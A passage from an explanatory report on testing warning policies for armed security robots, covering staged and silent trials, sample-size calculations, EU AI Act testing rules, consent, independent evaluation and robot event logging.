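Security games offer some reassurance about this division. The attacker in Xu and colleagues' model knows how often the defender guards each target and how often it bluffs, but the defence still works because he does not know whether there is a guard today. In the experiment by Cranford and colleagues, one group of players learned exactly what share of the warnings on each computer were false. They attacked in 81.1% of trials, which was not significantly different from the 79.4% in the group that was not told. Publishing the figure did little damage there, though experienced criminals might make better use of it.

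The waiting time is the hardest detail to classify as public or secret. A harmless person would benefit from knowing that he has at least eight seconds to respond, but an attacker could plan around the same number. The owner could publish a minimum wait and let the actual wait vary above it. The minimum would apply only while nobody is attacking, so the robot would not have to keep waiting if someone attacked during the eight seconds.

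Secrecy can also protect a bad policy. A company might call its rules "tactical" to hide that its robot threatens people on weak evidence or gives them only one second to obey. An independent inspector should therefore have access to the private rules and the power to stop the robot's use. The inspector could check those rules against the published policy without revealing them to attackers.

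## How could a warning policy be tested?

The policy proposed above rests partly on guesses about how harmless people and attackers would respond to a robot's warnings. A team could replace some of those guesses with measurements by running five tests, each closer to real use than the last. The sequence and its thresholds are proposals, and nobody has run the full sequence.

Each test should compare the same four conditions. In the station they might be:

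- No warning: the robot acts without announcing anything.
- Short warning: "Drop the knife or I'll use the Taser."
- Warning with a reason: "You're holding a knife near other passengers. Drop it or I'll use the Taser."
- Warning with a visible step up: the robot gives the short warning while raising the Taser.

One of the last two conditions adds a reason to the short warning and the other adds a raised weapon, so the team could measure the effect of each, which wasn't possible in the police training trials.

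### What to count

The team should count injuries separately for addressees, bystanders and defenders (the officers or guards who respond), and record how serious each injury was and what caused it. As in the rule above, damage to the robot does not count.

Four other measures matter:

- *Compliance within the time allowed* is the share of addressees who do what the robot asks before its deadline. If a silent robot has asked for nothing, the team can count how many people stop or leave within the same number of seconds.
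- *Mistaken force* is force against someone who posed no threat, had already complied or could not have understood the warning. Reviewers should first judge the threat from video without sound, so that they don't know which warning the person heard.
- *Delay* is the time between the moment the robot had grounds to act and the moment it acted. The team should also record every attack that began or succeeded in that time.
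- *False warnings* are warnings to harmless people and threats that the robot could not or would not carry out. The two need separate counts, because better sensors might reduce the first kind but not the second.

It is tempting to judge a policy by how often the robot uses force, which is easy to count. But a robot can use less force by letting attacks succeed, as in this invented example:

| Per 1,000 encounters | Old policy | New policy |
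|---|---|---|
| Uses of force | 50 | 30 |
| Addressees injured | 20 | 12 |
| Bystanders injured | 4 | 14 |
| Defenders injured | 6 | 8 |

Force falls by 40%, but the number of people hurt rises from 30 to 34, and injuries to bystanders more than triple.

The force rate can also fall because the robot challenges more people. If the new policy led it to challenge another 1,000 commuters carrying umbrellas, the same 30 uses of force would be divided by 2,000 encounters, and the rate would drop from 3% to 1.5% even though no one was safer. The team should therefore define an encounter by something that happens before the robot decides whether to warn, such as its camera detecting a long object in someone's hand.

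### When to stop

The team should set its stopping rules before it sees any results. Stopping means halting the programme, finding the cause and returning to an earlier test.

| Test | Main outcomes | Result that stops the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Share of people who can say what to do, and what will happen otherwise, within five seconds | Under 80% in any group of listeners |
| Computer simulation | Harm to each group under many different assumptions | An attacker who knows the published rules causes more harm than if the robot did nothing |
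| Staged encounters | Compliance in time, successful attacks, mistaken force | Successful attacks rise by ten percentage points, or a warning increases mistaken force |
| Silent running | Mistaken force the software would have used, false warnings, reaction time | The software would have used force on anyone whom reviewers judge harmless |
| Field trial without weapons | Injuries to each group, compliance in time, false warnings | A death or serious injury that the robot probably helped to cause, or a clear rise in injuries to any one group |

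### Comprehension and simulation

The museum study by Schreiter and colleagues is a useful model for the comprehension test, but its conditions were easier than those of a real encounter. Visitors watched in groups of 5 to 30, and a sound marked the start and end of each message. The museum also attracts people who are keen on technology. The team did not report separate results by hearing or language.

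A test of warnings should recruit deaf people, people with learning disabilities, people who speak little of the local language and people who have drunk alcohol under supervision. Each should hear or see one warning in a noisy hall while doing something else. The researchers should then ask what they are supposed to do and what will happen if they refuse, without offering a list of answers. The test should also include a robot that gives no warning as a baseline, since some people will guess what they are supposed to do from its presence alone.

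Someone who understands a warning may still ignore it, so this test can rule out a bad warning but can't show that a good one works.

The team can use the computer simulation to test the policy against attackers who would be too dangerous to face in person. Some attackers should ignore every warning, some should rush forward when they hear one, and some should search for the best way to exploit the published rules. Simulated bystanders should sometimes freeze or run the wrong way.

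The simulation can show how much a warning would have to raise compliance to be worth giving, but it can't predict how many people will obey, because the programmers have to supply that number. The reason in the third condition takes about two seconds to say. Suppose those seconds raise the delay risk by 0.05, 30% of the people the robot warns are attackers, and force and attacks do equal harm. By the rule in the previous section, the reason is worth giving only if it raises compliance by more than 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

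### Staged encounters with a hidden operator

The next test needs people who can actually refuse. Volunteers could meet the robot in a mock station or in virtual reality while a hidden person controls what it says. Researchers call this the *Wizard of Oz* method. Schreiter's team used a version of it in which an operator steered the robot and triggered its messages by hand.

Some volunteers would carry a rubber knife and earn money by reaching a "victim". Others would carry an umbrella and have to reach a platform, without knowing that the robot might mistake them for attackers. A vibrating vest could stand in for the Taser, and each hit would cost the volunteer money. In the no-warning condition, the vest would vibrate without any announcement.

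The operator should see only what the robot's sensors detect and follow a fixed script. Otherwise the operator might notice that a volunteer is confused and rephrase the warning, and the team would be testing the operator's skill instead of the policy.

The volunteers know that nobody will shock them, so the overall compliance rate will probably be wrong. The differences between conditions are more trustworthy, but fear may affect some conditions more than others. A raised Taser may be a useful cue to a volunteer but make a frightened person panic, so the test is least reliable for the visible step up.

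### What validation studies say about simulators

Police forces already test officers in simulators, and researchers have compared some of these simulators with live exercises. *Police lethal force errors and stress physiology during video and live evaluation* (2023) covered 187 Canadian officers during their annual reassessment. Officers made an error if they shot when they should not have, or if they failed to use appropriate force when it was needed.

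| | At rest | Video scenarios | Live scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | – | 5.92% | 0.81% |
| Average maximum heart rate (beats per minute; resting average in the first column) | 78.5 | 114.6 | 126.8 |

Officers made about seven times as many errors on video, although their hearts beat faster in the live scenarios. A simulator that produces a realistic heart rate may therefore still produce unrealistic decisions. However, the live and video scenarios were different. Nobody made an error in the live scenario where officers should have held fire, which involved a person in a mental health crisis. The error rate was 7.55% in the two video scenarios where officers should have held fire, but those may have been harder.

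The equipment also projected pre-recorded video onto a wall. A recorded suspect can't respond to what an officer says, so this kind of simulator is of little use for testing warnings.

Virtual reality can respond to what a participant does, and the evidence that it produces realistic stress is fairly encouraging. *Virtual reality training for police officers* (2023) compared virtual and real-life exercises among 237 Dutch officers. Perceived stress and average heart rate did not differ significantly, but peak heart rate was higher in real life and mental effort was higher in virtual reality.

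But the real exercise was a single 40-minute scenario with actors and smoke bombs, and the virtual one had three scenarios of about six minutes each. The researchers also told officers not to run while wearing the headsets, which could explain the lower peaks. Only 54 officers took part in the heart-rate measurements, too few to show that the two kinds of training are equally stressful.

The trade site Police1 reports a similar result from ALERRT, a Texas centre that trains police to respond to active attacks. Officers' stress rose sharply in virtual reality, much as it did in a live scenario, although they knew they were safe. A broader review, *Heart rate variability in police research*, calls the findings on virtual reality mixed.

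Better graphics may not solve the problem. *A Framework for the Testing and Validation of Simulated Environments* warns that a detailed, realistic scene may have little to do with how well a simulation works. *The role of simulator immersion on learning and transfer of decision-making skill*, a four-week study of sports training, found that the information in a simulation mattered more than how immersive it was. For a warning test, the team should probably spend its money on realistic timing and responses for the robot before it improves the look of the station.

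All the police studies measured the people holding the guns, but a test of warnings depends on how the person facing the gun behaves. None of these studies checked whether a volunteer in that role reacts as a real suspect would.

### Running the software silently

In the fourth test, the software receives live video and sound from real police encounters and records what it would do, but nobody sees its decisions until afterwards. The team can run all four conditions on the same encounter because none of them affects what happens.

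Hospitals already test AI in this way. *The silent trial* describes a model for predicting whether a blockage was causing swelling in infants' kidneys. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, the model scored 0.90 in development but only 0.50 on new patients. The researchers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the model scored 0.85 to 0.91 in two further silent trials.

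A robot's software could fail in the same way if its designers trained it on summer footage and used it in winter, when people wear thick gloves and carry umbrellas. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends silent tests to check for such shifts, missing data, slow responses and cases the system was not designed to handle. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds that developers should document how the system handles deliberately difficult inputs before it moves to the next stage. For the robot, such inputs might include a child with a toy sword, or glare that hides someone's hands.

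Reviewers can compare the software's decision with the officer's, but they can't assume the officer was right. If the officer fired and the software would have warned, they have to judge which decision was better without knowing whether the man would have obeyed a warning. Also, once the officer has shouted at the man, every later frame shows him reacting to the officer, so only the software's decisions up to that point can be compared cleanly.

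*AI as an intervention* makes the general point that silent trials can show how a model behaves, but prospective trials, especially randomised ones, are needed to measure its effect on outcomes. In a silent trial of a warning policy, nobody hears the warnings, so the trial cannot measure compliance.

Even if the software would have used force on none of 1,000 harmless people in a test, the true rate of mistaken force could be about 3 in 1,000.

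### A field trial without weapons

The last test puts a robot in front of the public but leaves any force to a human guard nearby. It could start in car parks that close at night and later move to stations. The warnings have to be true, so the conditions change slightly:

- No warning: the robot silently records the person and calls the guard.
- Short warning: "Please leave now, or a guard will remove you."
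- Warning with a reason: "This car park is closed. Please leave now, or a guard will remove you."
- Warning with a visible step up: the robot gives the short warning, switches on a bright light and rolls forward one metre.

The guard still gives any warning the law requires, including to people whom the robot has not warned.

The team should check that each robot gives the required warning and that a person standing where the addressee stood could hear it. Jefferys and colleagues found that evaluations of police reforms rarely check whether police carried out the reforms as planned. They also found that use of force and complaints fell by 31% in the two studies where officers or departments had volunteered, but did not clearly change where participation was mandatory. The difference between these results was not statistically significant. Stations that volunteer may still have unusually keen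 guards, so the trial should include some that did not volunteer.

This trial can show whether people leave when an unarmed robot asks them to, and whether anyone gets hurt as a result. Good results would not establish that an armed version is safe, because the trial doesn't test how people respond to a robot that might shock them.

### How many encounters would a trial need?

Trials usually aim for 80% *power*, which means that if the policy has the effect the team is looking for, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting it. They also usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference, in either direction, when there is none. For two equal groups, or *arms*, the number of encounters needed in each is about

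n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two arms, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and error rate: (1.96 + 0.842)². To detect a fall in injuries from 4% to 3% of encounters, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0291) / 0.0001, or about 5,300.

| Change to detect | Encounters per arm |
|---|---|
| Understanding rises from 35% to 50% | 170 |
| Successful staged attacks rise from 20% to 30% | 290 |
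| Compliance rises from 60% to 70% | 350 |
| Near misses fall from 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 |
| Injuries fall from 4% to 3% | 5,300 |
| Deaths fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 | 470,000 |

A hundred robots, each with one encounter a day, would take about 26 years to complete both arms of the deaths trial. The team should therefore record near misses, such as an attacker getting within arm's reach of someone before stopping. But a fall in near misses matters only if near misses tend to precede real injuries, which the team would also have to check.

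Detecting small effects also takes a large trial. If giving a reason needs to raise compliance from 60% to only 61.5% to be worth the two seconds it takes, the team would need nearly 17,000 encounters per arm to detect that increase.

Counting each group's injuries separately also makes changes harder to detect. If bystanders suffer only a tenth of the injuries, detecting a drop in their injury rate from 0.4% to 0.3% of encounters takes about 55,000 encounters per arm. A realistic trial will therefore miss many changes in the risk to bystanders, so reviewers should examine every bystander injury individually.

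Comparing each of the three warnings with silence raises the required sample size again, because each added comparison increases the chance of a false positive. With a standard correction, the injury trial needs about 7,100 encounters in each of its four arms, or about 28,000 in total.

These figures assume that every encounter is independent, but encounters at the same station share crowds, lighting and guards. If the team chose a condition at random for each encounter, regular travellers would also hear several different warnings, and one could affect their response to the next. Engel gave a similar reason for randomising whole police divisions in Louisville, telling PERF, which developed the ICAT course, that trained officers working alongside untrained ones would contaminate the experiment.

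Assigning whole stations avoids most of this, but the team must then multiply the sample size by the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of encounters at each station. The ICC, or *intraclass correlation*, measures how similar encounters at the same station are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than encounters at different stations, and 1 if they are identical. With 200 encounters per station and an ICC of 0.01, the design effect is 2.99. The injury trial then needs about 15,800 encounters per arm, at 79 stations, and the deaths trial needs 1.4 million per arm. The ICC for deaths may be smaller, but even at 0.001 that trial would need about 565,000 per arm.

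Running the trial longer helps only up to a point. With an ICC of 0.01, even an unlimited number of encounters at one station provides no more information than 100 independent ones, so the injury trial needs at least 53 stations per arm however long it lasts. A small owner could not run it alone. Engel had the same problem with the University of Cincinnati's campus police, who used force too rarely to show whether ICAT had any effect, and she had to find a larger department. Several owners could pool their stations, perhaps in a stepped-wedge trial if they all want the robots eventually.

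### Attackers and software that change

A trial that lasts three months may end before attackers have learned how the robot behaves. The team should publish the policy beforehand and compare results from the first months with those from the last. It could also keep paying volunteers to look for weaknesses in a closed copy of the site, since serious attackers may be too rare to appear in the trial. Harmless people will adapt too, and a commuter who stops at the first warning out of surprise may ignore later ones.

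If the manufacturer updates the robot's software every month, a year-long trial tests twelve versions and may not have enough data on any of them. The team should use one version throughout and allow only urgent safety repairs. It should specify in advance how it will handle those repairs, as the guidance on heart drugs recommends for medical AI trials. Any change that affects when the robot warns or recommends force should go back through the silent test, and the team should analyse encounters before and after the change separately.

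The same rule should apply once the trial is over. Otherwise the owner could quote good results for software that the robots no longer run.

### Ethics approval and consent

An ethics committee should review every test that involves people. Staged encounters need particular care because researchers let volunteers wrongly believe that a machine is making the decisions. The researchers should warn volunteers beforehand that the encounter may be frightening, let them leave at any time and explain the deception afterwards.

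In the European Union, field trials of some AI systems also need official approval. The EU AI Act's *Article 60* sets the conditions for testing high-risk systems outside special supervised schemes. Whether it covers a particular station robot depends on how the law classifies the robot. A 2026 amendment added *Article 60a*, which lets member states allow similar tests of AI in certain other regulated products, including some drones.

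Article 60 requires the organisation running the test to submit a plan to a national regulator. If the regulator does not reply within 30 days, the plan generally counts as approved, which is a weak safeguard when the robot being tested threatens people. A test may last six months and be extended once for another six. Our hundred robots would have 36,500 encounters in that year. This would be enough for the four-arm injury trial if encounters were independent, but it is far too few because clustering triples the number needed.

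Article 60 also requires that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Nobody can reverse an electric shock, so the test probably couldn't include one. The organisation must report any serious incident and fix the problem immediately or, if it can't, suspend or end the test.

Consent is the hardest condition to meet in a public place. People taking part must normally give informed consent and may withdraw without giving a reason. Article 61, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires the testers to date and document the consent and give each person a copy. Testers can do this with the staff of a closed warehouse, but not with everyone who passes through a station.

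The law lets law enforcement test without consent when asking for it would make the test impossible. The test must then have no negative effect on the people involved, and their personal data must be deleted afterwards. A false warning that sends a traveller running for the stairs would arguably count as a negative effect. Police tests go into a non-public part of the EU's register, so travellers may have no way of finding out about them.

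A cautious team would begin at sites where everyone can consent. In a public trial, it should put up clear signs in several languages, offer another route that avoids the robot and give people a way to have their recordings deleted. Signs are weaker than consent, because travellers in a hurry may not read them or have time to take the other route. The ethics committee should hear from people who use the station before deciding whether the remaining risk is small enough.

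### Independent evaluation and records

The owner and the manufacturer both gain if the robot appears to work, so neither should analyse the results. An independent team should register its measures and stopping rules in advance and publish the findings whatever they are. A separate safety board should review each injury as it happens and have the power to switch the robots off.

The evaluators can check the owner's account only if the robot keeps good records. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, proposed a draft standard for a robot version of an aircraft flight recorder. Such a device would help investigators examine near misses as well as accidents. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) lists what it should record, including sensor readings, the robot's position, motor commands and high-level decisions.

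The most relevant published standard is IEEE 7001, from a large engineering association. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which sets separate levels of transparency for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The levels run from 0 to 5. For investigators they are:

1. A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident
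2. A time-stamped log of sensor readings, users' commands and the robot's movements
3. A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions
4. The reasons for those decisions
5. Tools that help investigators visualise the log

In one of the draft's examples, a hospital vacuum cleaner needs only level 3, because it has few behaviours and does not learn. A robot that warns people should meet at least level 4, because without a record of the robot's reasons, an investigator could see that it skipped a warning but couldn't tell whether it had detected an attack or had failed to notice that the man was lowering the knife.

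The draft also says that an autonomous system should identify itself as one at the start of any interaction. This matters for a warning because a man who thinks he is talking to an officer may expect the robot to understand an explanation it can't process.

The association published the final version as IEEE 7001-2021, according to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. A claim that a robot complies with the standard may not mean much, because the draft required only level 1 for one of the five groups. Under that rule, a robot with a user manual and no recorder could qualify. The owner should therefore state the robot's level for each group.

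The EU's AI law separately requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, as VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) explains, but the technical standards for doing so have been slow to arrive. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that neither the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, nor its European counterpart was final. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes the international standard as a general set of requirements for logging events in AI systems. A trial team would still have to decide how to record a warning.

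At a minimum, each record should contain the exact words and signals, how loud they were at the person's position, the time the robot allowed, the person's response, the software version and any exception the robot relied on. The robot should send a copy to the evaluators as events happen, so that the owner can't alter it after someone gets hurt.
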